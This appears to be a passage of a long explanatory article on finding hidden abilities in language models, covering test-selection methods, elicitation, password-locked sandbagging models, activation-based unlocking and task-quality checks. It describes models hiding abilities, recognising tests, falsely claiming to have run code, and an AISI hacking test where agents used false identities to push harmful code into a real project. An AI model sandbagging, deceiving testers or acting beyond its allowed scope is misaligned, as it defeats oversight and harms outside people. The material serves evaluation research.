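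Neither rule responds directly to the scores, because the variance formula doesn't contain y. If a model unexpectedly scores 95% in a region where it had failed everything, the predictions nearby go up but the uncertainty doesn't, so the surprise doesn't lead to more tests there. The scores can change the order of the tests only if the software re-estimates the kernel's settings as results come in, for example by shortening l after finding that neighbours differ. This seems like a serious drawback for a search meant to find surprises.

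### What the experiments found

The team first tried the rules on a curve with a known formula, a rapid oscillation that dies away. In each of 200 runs, the software could sample 32 noisy points on the curve, starting with two chosen at random. The total-variance rule reduced both the prediction error and the uncertainty faster.

In mathematics, an earlier version of the paper covers 78 abilities with 8,529 tasks, or about 109 tasks per ability. The abstract of a later version gives 433 abilities and 11,800 tasks, or about 27 per ability.

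In the earlier version, OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks for all 78 abilities. The researchers then split the abilities in half. The software revealed scores from one half one at a time, again starting with two random ones, to predict the scores in the other half. The experiment therefore reused results the researchers already had, which is a fair way to check a prediction method because the check requires the true scores.

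The two rules reduced the prediction error at a similar rate, while the total-variance rule reduced the uncertainty faster. Results with other subject models were much the same. The faster drop in uncertainty is to be expected, because the total-variance rule is designed to reduce the Gaussian process's own estimate of its uncertainty, and that estimate is only as good as the assumptions behind it. There is therefore little evidence that the total-variance rule gives better predictions on real abilities.

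According to the later abstract, ACE gets "within 0.01 RMSE of exhaustive evaluation" after testing less than half of the abilities. RMSE, or root mean squared error, is a typical size of error, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 is one percentage point.

The 0.01 is probably the gap between two errors, meaning that predictions based on less than half of the abilities were nearly as accurate as predictions based on all of them. Both sets of predictions could still be off by 10 or 15 points for a typical ability. ACE could hardly predict an untested score to within a point, because no predictor can foresee the part of a score that is due to chance. If a model solves 80% of all tasks of a certain kind, chance alone gives its score on a random set of 27 such tasks a standard deviation of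 almost 8 points. The result suggests that the later tests added little to the predictor, which is useful when deciding when to stop testing, but it is weaker evidence that the predictions are right.

How much money this saves depends on the tasks. Mathematical questions that a model answers in text are cheap to run, and the tester also pays for the scientist model to write the tasks and reference answers, so halving the number of attempts may save little. The savings are larger when each attempt takes an AI agent several hours or needs a human expert to grade it. The team has shown that the method works in mathematics, where descriptions are precise and the areas are well established, but it may not transfer easily to more expensive fields.

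The researchers also compared generated tasks with human-written ones on the seven topics in MATH. OpenAI's o1 averaged 83% on the generated tasks and 95% on the originals, and o3-mini averaged 89% and 97%. The gap between the two models was 6 points on the generated tasks but only 2 on MATH, where both were close to the maximum. The team thinks the wider spread of scores indicates that the generated tasks reveal strengths and weaknesses better. The generated tasks may also contain more wrong reference answers, which would lower a strong model's score too, and the averages alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

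### Whether similar abilities get similar scores

ACE's predictions rest on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that scores change gradually from one point on the map to the next. The earlier text includes the scores of five models on each ability, which allows a rough check. The first three abilities in this table all belong to the area of calculus and real analysis:

| Ability | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o1-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
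|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integral calculus | 87% | 81% | 85% | 58% | 70% |
| Limits and continuity | 67% | 64% | 47% | 23% | 49% |
| Lebesgue integration | 39% | 46% | 13% | 69% | 5% |
| Abstract algebra | 91% | 97% | 92% | 9% | 87% |

Lebesgue integration is a more general theory of the integral, which students usually learn at university after years of ordinary calculus. Four of the five models did much worse on it than on ordinary integrals. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, which had the lowest score of the five on integral calculus and on limits but the highest on Lebesgue integration, by 23 points. A tester who had seen only its calculus results would probably have predicted a poor score on Lebesgue integration and skipped the test.

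This may not be a real strength. o1-mini scored 9% on abstract algebra, where the much weaker Llama 3.1 70B scored 87%, so something other than mathematical skill was probably lowering o1-mini's scores on some abilities. The model may have written its answers in a format the software couldn't read. Whatever the cause, the scores a tester would have given the predictor did not vary smoothly from one ability to the next.

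In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, Llama 3.1 70B scored 79% on recurrence relations, which are rules that compute each number in a sequence from earlier ones, but only 1% on Stirling numbers of the second kind. These count the ways to divide a set into groups and can be computed with a simple recurrence relation. None of the five models scored above 17% on them. When every model fails a routine textbook topic, faulty tasks are at least as likely an explanation as a shared weakness.

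In other places the scores are very smooth. All five models scored 100% on natural deduction, predicate logic, proof by contradiction and proof by induction. A predictor will do well there, but a tester learns little from predicting full marks for every model. Smooth regions like this can keep the average error low even if the predictor misses the few abilities that stand out.

Those few matter most in a search for hidden abilities. Suppose the model can decode the bifid cipher from the first section but fails at the ciphers most like it. On the map, the bifid cipher lies halfway between two tested ciphers, each 0.5 away, and the model scored 20% on both. With the same kernel and scale as before, the Gaussian process predicts a score of 16% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The true score could be 90%, but both the largest-variance and total-variance rules would give this test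 low priority because the prediction looks so certain.

ACE is most likely to miss an ability whose description resembles things the model does badly. It is less likely to miss an ability with an unusual description, because that ability has no neighbours, so its variance stays high and the largest-variance rule selects it for testing early.

Methods that don't use Gaussian processes can have this problem too. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) studies when a limited set of tests can guarantee something about a whole family of tasks. In one of the two cases it analyses, a model has to perform well in several environments, each with its own mix of tasks. The number of tests needed depends on the χ²-radius, which measures how far the environments lie from a single common mix. When the environments are similar, results carry over between them, but when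 they are very different, the tester needs many more tests. ACE saves money by assuming that results carry over between similar descriptions, so its savings can be trusted only to the extent that this assumption holds.

### Looking for high scores instead

The Vector Institute team mentions another rule for testers who want to find what a model is best at. The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score:

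UCB(x) = mean(x) + β × standard deviation(x)

The tester chooses β, and a larger value favours unexplored parts of the map over the neighbourhood of known strengths. Unlike the two variance rules, this rule responds to scores. If a model does well on one kind of cipher, the predictions for similar ciphers rise, and the software tests those ciphers next. The team proposes this rule as an option but did not report trying it on the mathematical abilities.

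This rule would help a tester map a strength after finding part of it, but it would not find the bifid cipher. With β set to 2, the cipher gets 16 + 2 × 3.5 = 23. An ability far from any test gets 60 + 2 × 20 = 100, so the software would test that ability, and nearly every other, before the cipher. The rule is even worse than the variance rules at finding the cipher, because the cipher's low predicted score also lowers its priority. Both terms depend on the smoothness assumption, so combining them differently doesn't remove it.

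A simple precaution is to use part of the budget to test abilities chosen at random. If 240 abilities remain untested, choosing 40 at random gives each a one-in-six chance of being tested. That chance isn't high, but it doesn't depend on the map being right, and the results also show how often the predictor is badly wrong.

A tester could also base the map on results instead of descriptions, placing two abilities close together if the same models tend to succeed at both. Based on the figures above, such a map would separate Lebesgue integration from ordinary calculus, since o1-mini came last at one and first at the other. This method requires scores from several other models, and it would still miss an ability that only the newest model has, because older models would have failed at both that ability and its neighbours.

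The list of abilities stayed fixed in the published experiments, but the Vector Institute team hopes to let ACE generate new ones during the search. The software would choose an unexplored spot on the map, and a model would turn its coordinates back into a description of an ability. This is difficult because many steps separate the description from the coordinates, and the resulting description may not belong at the chosen spot. The new abilities would fill gaps between those on the list, but the software would still choose where to look using a map of descriptions.

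### Searching for stated goals

AutoBencher (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) searches for topics that produce a set of questions with the properties the user specifies, rather than covering a field evenly. For a test of knowledge, the user might specify difficult questions, topics that matter to people, and novel results.

A language model proposes topics and writes questions about each, using a source such as an encyclopedia article. The tested models have to answer without the source, which makes the reference answers more reliable than theirs. The software then tests several models and measures how well each topic meets goals such as difficulty and novelty. Difficulty depends on how many mistakes the best model makes. Novelty depends on how poorly the models' results on existing benchmarks predict their results on the new questions. The software gives these measurements to the language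 model, which proposes more topics, and the cycle repeats.

AutoBencher's novelty goal rewards topics where predictions of model results fail, which is almost the reverse of ACE's approach of saving money by relying on such predictions. A topic on which a generally weak model beats strong ones would count as novel, and a search for hidden abilities should find such topics. However, AutoBencher can measure novelty only after writing the questions and testing the models, so it has to pay for every topic it rejects.

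The difficulty goal is less suitable because it leads the search toward things models can't do. A tester looking for abilities could replace it with a goal that rewards topics where the subject model does better than its other scores would suggest. Any such goal also rewards bad questions. If the reference answers on a topic are wrong, even the best models will fail and the models' ranking will be scrambled, so the topic will look both difficult and novel. A search over many rounds will tend to collect such topics unless someone checks the questions.

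### Sorting questions that already exist

EvalTree (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a cheaper approach that looks for weaknesses in a model's existing benchmark results. A language model writes a short description of the ability each question requires. The software groups similar descriptions, then repeatedly divides the groups into smaller ones to form a tree. The trunk represents the whole benchmark, and the branches represent increasingly specific abilities, each described by a language model. EvalTree then calculates the tested model's success rate on every branch and lists the branches where it does poorly.

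The same tree can also show a strength that is hidden in an average. Suppose a model answers 60 of 200 combinatorics questions correctly, or 30%. If 12 of those questions are about Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, and the model gets 11 of them right, it scores 92% on that branch. EvalTree also uses descriptions to form its groups, but it has real results for every question, so a poor grouping can make a strength harder to see without producing a false prediction.

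But small branches produce false alarms, just as five attempts per family did in ACD. In a tree with 200 branches of five questions each, a model with a 30% chance on every question would get at least four right on about six branches by luck. EvalTree guards against this with a statistical test. For more certainty, a tester could write new questions for the promising branches and check whether the model still scores high.

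EvalTree adds no questions, so it can't find an ability that the benchmark doesn't test. It would also work on a generated suite. After an ACE-style search, a tester could use it to look for branches where the model scored far above the predictions. That comparison requires testing at least some abilities in every branch, including those where the predictor predicts failure with high confidence.

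## How to get the tested model to show what it can do

ACD, ACE and related methods decide which tests to run. Whether the subject model shows an ability also depends on elicitation, which includes how the request is worded, how much room the model has to reason and how many attempts it gets.

### Why a failed task is weak evidence

A failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability when a model with the ability would often fail too. In the bifid cipher example from the first section, the bare request worked in 2% of attempts and the longer one in 61%. If a model without the ability never succeeds, 20 failures in a row with the bare request are only about 1.5 times as likely from that model as from one that can decode the cipher. With the longer request, three failures in a row are about 17 times as likely.

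In a real search the tester doesn't know these percentages, because nobody knows the best prompt in advance. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks with the prompt in use. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. Asking the model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't, because the dictionary supplies the ability. A tester can prove that a model possesses an ability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but can't prove that the model lacks it just by trying prompts that fail, because a better one may exist.

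According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test set-up. The study cites 2024 work by METR in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain AI agent tasks much more than changing the model version did.

### From a new prompt to further training

Testers have six main means of elicitation, roughly in order of cost:

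| Means | Access it requires | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Ordinary use of the model | The new wording may give away the answer |
| Worked examples | Ordinary use, with room for a longer prompt | The examples may supply the method |
| More reasoning time | Control over the length limit or reasoning setting | An answer cut off early looks like a failure |
| Repeated attempts | Ordinary use, plus a way to check every answer | Some guesses will be right |
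| Tools | Software that carries out the model's commands on an isolated computer | A broken tool looks like a weak model |
| Further training | The model's weights, or a training service from the provider | Training may teach the ability |

Rewording a request reveals abilities that depend on phrasing or on who seems to be asking. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Worked examples help when a model has the skill but misunderstands the format or standard of answer the tester wants. If the tester wants to know whether the model can find the method by itself, the examples should show only the format.

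Longer reasoning helps with abilities that take many steps, because the text a model has written becomes part of its input and can store intermediate results. ACD's limit of 1,000 tokens leaves little room for this. A limit of 20,000 would leave more, but each attempt could then generate up to 20 times as much text.

Tools let a model search for information, run a long calculation or repair a program after seeing the error message. Testers usually add a scaffold, software that runs the model in a loop and may summarise earlier steps when the record gets too long. Such a test reveals an ability of the model together with its tools. Further training can't replace this test, since a model trained on a task without a calculator still won't show what it could do with one.

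### How many attempts are enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, twenty attempts produce at least one success 33% of the time, and a hundred attempts do so 87% of the time.

The formula also shows how little a run of failures rules out. After 20 failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

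(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A model that succeeds once in every eight attempts could have produced those 20 failures. The tester needs 299 attempts without a success to bring the bound below 1%. Even then, the bound applies only to that prompt and to similar tasks.

Repeated attempts at the same task may not be independent. If a model always solves 2% of the tasks in a family and never solves the others, a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen task still have only a 2% chance of producing a success. A tester who doesn't know whether attempts are independent should spread them over many tasks. Repeated attempts also make lucky guesses more likely. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 97% chance of being right at least once in twelve attempts.

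A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries can still be useful if the user can check its answers. A programmer can run each piece of code and keep the one that works, but a patient who asks for a diagnosis can't tell which answer is right.

Companies differ in how much they disclose about their elicitation methods. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared what eight developers had reported for their leading models. OpenAI reported up to 12 attempts per task in some hacking tests, Google DeepMind 10 to 50, and Anthropic five in a virology test. OpenAI also reported further training but did not specify which tests this was for. The comparison lists no elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

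### Models with a password

Measuring how well elicitation works on ordinary models is hard because nobody knows what hidden abilities they have. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this by training models to hide abilities. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on two kinds of examples. The example answer was good when the prompt contained a password, and came from a much weaker model when the password was missing or wrong. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

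The team then tried to recover the good performance without using the password. They tested programming, competition mathematics, explanations of faults in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks that required a long answer, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples. The team thinks this is probably because a full solution contains more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

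Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. This often worked even in models with a separate password for each subject, though results on MMLU varied. The finding is encouraging for testers, who rarely have good examples for every task they care about.

The method did much worse with poor examples. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their real level, regardless of the number of examples. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by training it on answers from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions from such tests. The same problem would arise with abilities beyond what human experts can demonstrate. When the task was explaining faulty code, even training on good examples never matched the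 model's performance with the password.

When no good examples exist but testers can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning instead. One version ran for 50 rounds. In each round, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the software kept the best 64 answers, and the model trained on them. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. In mathematics it did much worse when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because there were too few correct answers to learn from. By the formula above, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 6% chance of at least one success in a round of 640.

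These results are probably too optimistic for abilities that nobody has deliberately hidden. The team had trained the models to do well on these same tasks before or while locking them, so the ability was easy to bring out. Some of the locks were also fragile. On two of the four kinds of task, training on the weak model's own answers slightly improved accuracy, which should not have happened. In another experiment, very small models trained with a lock from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards.

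### Changing a model from the inside

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to elicit planted abilities, which researchers have deliberately concealed in a model. (A later section covers blind tests of whole searches on such models.) According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and further training could both recover hidden abilities, but only further training worked for programming. Steering failed. It adds a fixed amount, in a chosen direction, to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

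In August 2026 Le and colleagues reported that a different way of changing activations could match further training. They recorded the activations of a locked model on about 40 pairs of prompts, with and without the password, and took the average difference as a direction v. Then they applied this change while the model answered new questions:

new h = h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v has length 1, and hᵀv is the current position of h along v. The formula replaces that position with t\*, the average position when the model has the password. In one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked position was −28 and the unlocked position was +68. Accuracy stayed low until the new position reached roughly +31, then rose sharply. This threshold may explain the earlier failure, since steering that stops short of it has almost no effect.

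On eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the method recovered 94–101% of the difference between locked and unlocked accuracy on school science questions. Further training recovered 90–103%. Changing the activations in a random direction recovered almost nothing. The method also worked on three models specialised in programming, but on a general model it recovered only 39% of the difference on programming questions and made some of its other answers worse.

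However, Le and colleagues used the password to find the direction and the target position, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their models without it. A version that used no password recovered only about 28% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. The method therefore suits a tester who can already get the model to answer honestly on some tasks. These tasks can be harmless, because a direction found on school science also unlocked the hazardous knowledge. But a direction found in a model that was told to answer badly did not unlock a model that was trained to do so.

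Both this method and further training largely failed on models with an added safeguard called circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's activations as it runs. These models still had the ability, since removing the safeguard restored the ordinary locked model. On one of them, the method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the team counted only the answer letter, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure for coherent answers was 35%.

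*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) applies a related idea to attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. All these methods require access to the model's internals, which ordinary customers of a commercial model don't have.

### Whether training revealed the ability or taught it

If a model fails a task, trains on some examples and then succeeds, it may have had the ability all along or it may have learned it from the examples. The scores before and after training can be the same in both cases. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the model had to absorb from the examples to succeed.

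Their measure uses the model's loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct answer. A model that guesses among four options gives the correct one a probability of 25%, for a loss of 2 bits. At 87% the loss is about 0.2 bits. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the average loss of the fully trained model on new examples.

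Suppose, using invented figures, that two models both start at a loss of 2 bits and end at 0.2 after 100 examples. The first drops to 0.2 after one example, so its EDL is 2 + 99 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.1, so its EDL is 110 − 20 = 90 bits. The first model almost certainly had the ability already, because 1.8 bits is far too little information to teach a subject. The second probably learned it from the examples. Part of an early drop can also come from learning the answer format, so a tester should make the format clear before training starts.

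*Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often bring out a large part of its best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap.

A low number is easier to interpret next to a control. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train only a random fraction of the parameters they would normally train. They compare the subject model with similar models that lack the behaviour, or compare the behaviour with others that the model doesn't have. The fraction has to be right, because no model learns anything if it is too small and every model learns everything if it is too large.

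One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Earlier researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered this. Training with 5% of the usual parameters brought out 64% as much of this behaviour as full training did. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Developers may have trained the model specifically against those two behaviours, which could also make them harder to learn. A test on Google's Gemma 3 avoids this problem by using neutral controls. The model was already known to express distress in long conversations, and training it to express distress took fewer parameters than training it to answer in Greek or mention birds in almost every sentence.

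Kane and colleagues studied behaviours that the models were capable of but rarely showed, and they haven't tested their method against others in a realistic audit. Their method of comparison should still be useful for abilities. To check the bifid cipher, a tester could train the subject model on five solved examples and give a similar model the same training. The tester could also train the subject on a newly invented cipher of equal difficulty. If only the subject improves, and only on the bifid cipher, the training most likely revealed an ability it already had. If the similar model improves just as much, or the subject learns the new cipher just as fast, five examples may be enough to teach the bifid cipher.

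For some safety questions, it hardly matters whether a few examples taught the model an ability or revealed one it already had. If anyone can download a model and use five examples to get it to do something dangerous, its developer needs to know that.

### Abilities masked by chat training

The further training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant can hide abilities as well as add them. Besides refusing harmful requests, a chat model may have learned to avoid speculation. For example, it might decline to guess who wrote an unsigned draft even if it could identify the author. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several studies in which prompts recovered abilities that developers had tried to suppress or remove.

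Le and colleagues showed that training can mask an ability almost completely. They used reinforcement learning, which developers also use in chat training, to make a small model answer incorrectly in one kind of context. Its accuracy there was 4%, compared with 85% elsewhere, but changing its activations recovered 99% of the difference. The team trained the model to do this on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary chat training masks abilities.

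A developer can avoid much of the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version that follows instructions without the usual refusals. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this as one of the two common approaches to elicitation, along with training a model for the specific ability. Using a helpful-only model is convenient because the same model can serve for many tests. Outside testers can do this only if the developer gives them such a model, and they still have to find good prompts for it.

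### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use.

They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. The scores also depended on elicitation, since using the same questions for every model lowered the score by as much as 0.08.

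The figures measure only whether the models can recognise a test when asked. During an ordinary task, the models may not consider whether they are being tested, or doing so may not change their behaviour. The measurement also depends on the models answering honestly, which the team did not test. In addition, the records of real use came from several models with different styles, and which model had produced a record explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed.

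Some models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.7 did this in about 9% of the records from one test of its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its tests. Such counts are lower bounds on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The same paper cites an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 which suggests that recognising a test can affect behaviour. When researchers changed the model's activations to make it mention tests less, it sometimes became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

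In a search for hidden abilities, a model's recognition that it is being tested casts more doubt on its failures than on its successes. *The Evaluation Differential* argues that a claim that something exists can survive the model knowing about the test, but a claim about how often it happens becomes weaker. A model that decodes a cipher during a test can decode that cipher, but if it fails, the tester also has to rule out that it failed because it recognised the test. Successes still need checking, because a model that recognises a particular benchmark may get the right answer without using the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable a test is alongside its results.

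### The risk of giving a model more freedom

More tools, fewer filters and more attempts make it easier to find an ability, but they also make a test more dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking test that AISI deliberately ran with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

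In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident about an hour later. Some of the actions had limited real-world effects, but the most serious attempts failed.

The test's design contributed to the agents' unsanctioned behavior. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and that no one was monitoring the runs live. The tasks were also nearly impossible, which may have led the agents to try more extreme solutions. This is a particular concern in a search for hidden abilities, which often includes tasks that may be too hard.

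Before this test, AISI had never seen an agent target real people in this way. What this implies about ordinary use is less clear. AISI told reporters that it didn't yet know when the agents had understood that their actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise avoid.

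Repeated attempts also increase the danger. Across all seven models, about 8% of runs led to actions against real targets. At that rate, 20 independent runs would have an 82% chance of leading to at least one such action. The actual runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that others had left behind.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI has tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests, and can now resume most of the paused tests. Testers now have to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. Most tasks in a generated suite, such as decoding a cipher or proving a theorem, can be done just as well on an isolated computer.

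## How to check the generated questions and their scoring

Even when elicitation brings out a model's best answers, a faulty question or a scoring error can lead testers to credit the model with an ability it lacks or miss one it has. A generated suite may contain thousands of tasks, so testers usually have another model check them all and then check a sample themselves.

### Faults that look like abilities

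| Fault | Usual effect | When it looks like a hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | A reasonable answer fails | Almost any answer counts as reasonable |
| Wrong reference answer | A correct answer fails | The subject model makes the same mistake as the scientist model |
| Broken scoring code | A correct answer in an unexpected format fails | The code also accepts wrong answers |
| Mistaken judge model | Depends on whether the judge is strict or generous | The judge accepts an answer that only sounds right |

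Most of these faults make a model look weaker than it is. The last column lists the cases that are dangerous for a search. For example, scoring code that looks for "12" anywhere in the reply will also accept "120" or a reply that lists every number up to 20. A shared mistake is most likely when the same model writes, answers and grades the tasks, as GPT-4o often did in ACD's main run.

Lu and colleagues give two examples of the opposite error, in which the judge failed answers they consider correct. GPT-4o correctly solved 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0 with 1 and −2.5, and it gave the right volume, 490π/3, for a cone with its top cut off. They say such errors can happen when software misreads an answer. The cone example is less clear, because the instructions asked for a detailed solution with every step and GPT-4o submitted only the result. A judge that took the instructions literally would have been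 right to fail it.

Asking a model to check the question first doesn't catch every error either. In *ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote questions from existing benchmarks and then verified the rewrites. It approved one question that required comparing speeds and distances but couldn't be solved because it left out the time. Three people with expertise in mathematics checked 100 of the rewritten school mathematics problems and found 96 correct.

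This method keeps the rewrites that models fail most often, so it tends to select faulty questions, as AutoBencher's difficulty goal does. The best model in the test correctly answered about 59% of the new mathematics problems. If it failed all the faulty ones, which make up four in a hundred, they would account for about a tenth of its failures. A search for hidden abilities instead picks out surprising successes, so it tends to collect those caused by questions that give away the answer or judges that are too generous.

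### A survey of ACD's tasks

Lu and colleagues paid people familiar with language models to review the tasks from the main run. Each reviewer saw a short description of a task, the ability it was meant to measure, the instructions and GPT-4o's final answer. They said whether the instructions made sense and matched the description, rated the difficulty, and decided whether GPT-4o had succeeded. They had up to two minutes per task and earned $0.25 for each. Their pay averaged $15.79 an hour, so they typically took just under a minute per task.

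The reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks valid. If that figure holds for the whole archive, about 100 of the 1,330 task families don't make sense or don't fit their descriptions. The reviewers didn't see the scoring code, so a sensible question with a broken scoring function could still count as valid.

To compare the automatic scores with people's verdicts, Lu and colleagues used F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of answers passed by the software that people also accepted. Recall, in this comparison, is the share of answers accepted by people that the software also passed. The formula is

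F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But F1 can be high even for a useless judge when most answers are correct. If people accept 75% of the answers, a judge that passes every answer has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.86. GPT-4o's success rate was above 75% in many areas of the archive, so we can't tell from F1 alone whether the scoring was much better than passing everything.

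The software passed answers that people rejected more often than it failed answers that people accepted. The first kind of error creates false discoveries, because it credits a model with an ability it lacks.

Agreement was also lower on the tasks that people rated "Very Difficult". The judge may have made more mistakes on these tasks, but so may the people, since a minute is too short to check a proof or a long calculation. The survey cost $329.25, which at $0.25 a task pays for fewer than one review per family. It therefore couldn't have settled doubtful cases across the archive by collecting several opinions on each family. As a result, the survey gives the least assurance about the hardest tasks, where a success would be most surprising.

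### Solving 180 tasks by hand

A slower check is to work out every answer. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, the paper that introduced ACE, did this for 180 mathematics tasks. They chose 12 abilities at random from three areas, took 15 tasks from each, solved the problems and compared their solutions with the verdict of the model that had checked the tasks:

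| | Model passed the task | Model rejected the task |
|---|---|---|
| Good task | 158 | 14 |
| Faulty task | 1 | 7 |

Of the 159 tasks that passed, one was wrong. At that rate, a benchmark of 8,529 tasks like the one in the main experiment would contain about 54 wrong ones. With only one error in the sample, though, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5%, or about 300 tasks. The model caught seven of the eight faulty tasks in the sample, but with so few, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all.

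The model also rejected 14 good tasks, twice the number of bad ones it caught. Losing good tasks at random only costs money, since the scientist model can write more. But some of these losses probably weren't random. The software expected the final answer on a single line and cut off longer answers, so the model could reject good tasks because their reference answers looked incomplete. An ability whose answers are usually matrices or tables could lose most of its tasks this way.

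Afkanpour and colleagues found other recurring faults. Some solutions rounded a number too early and carried the error into the final answer. The scientist model had written several questions at once, so some questions referred to earlier ones, which the subject model would not see. Many tasks for the same ability were too similar. A set of near-copies may reveal little about the ability even if every reference answer is correct. The next section discusses whether correct tasks measure the intended ability.

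This inspection is stronger evidence than ACD's survey, but it covered 12 abilities chosen at random, which didn't include Stirling numbers, where all five models in the previous comparison did badly. A random sample estimates the average error rate, but to find broken tasks, a tester should also inspect abilities with strange results, such as those where every model fails or where a weak model beats all the strong ones.

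### Comparing the models that write the tests

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well different models write tests. It started from four existing benchmarks on computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Software summarized each benchmark's topics, typical terms, and requirements for language and images. Counting versions in English and Chinese, and with and without visual material, there were nine settings.

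Six scientist models, one each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Meta, wrote a suite for every setting. The prompts set quotas for topics, question formats, difficulty levels and trick questions, and the software requested more tasks when a suite fell short of its quotas. A panel of ten models then attempted the tasks. A program compared their answers with the reference answers where possible, and a judge model graded the rest. Among the tasks that remained after filtering, the judge graded about 22% of the answers.

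Another model looked for tasks that were ambiguous or badly posed, or that had the wrong reference answer. It received the question and some of the panel's answers. The answers help because a task may be faulty if several good models agree on an answer that differs from the reference. The scientist models wrote 16,669 tasks, and the checks removed 10.7% of them, leaving 14,893.

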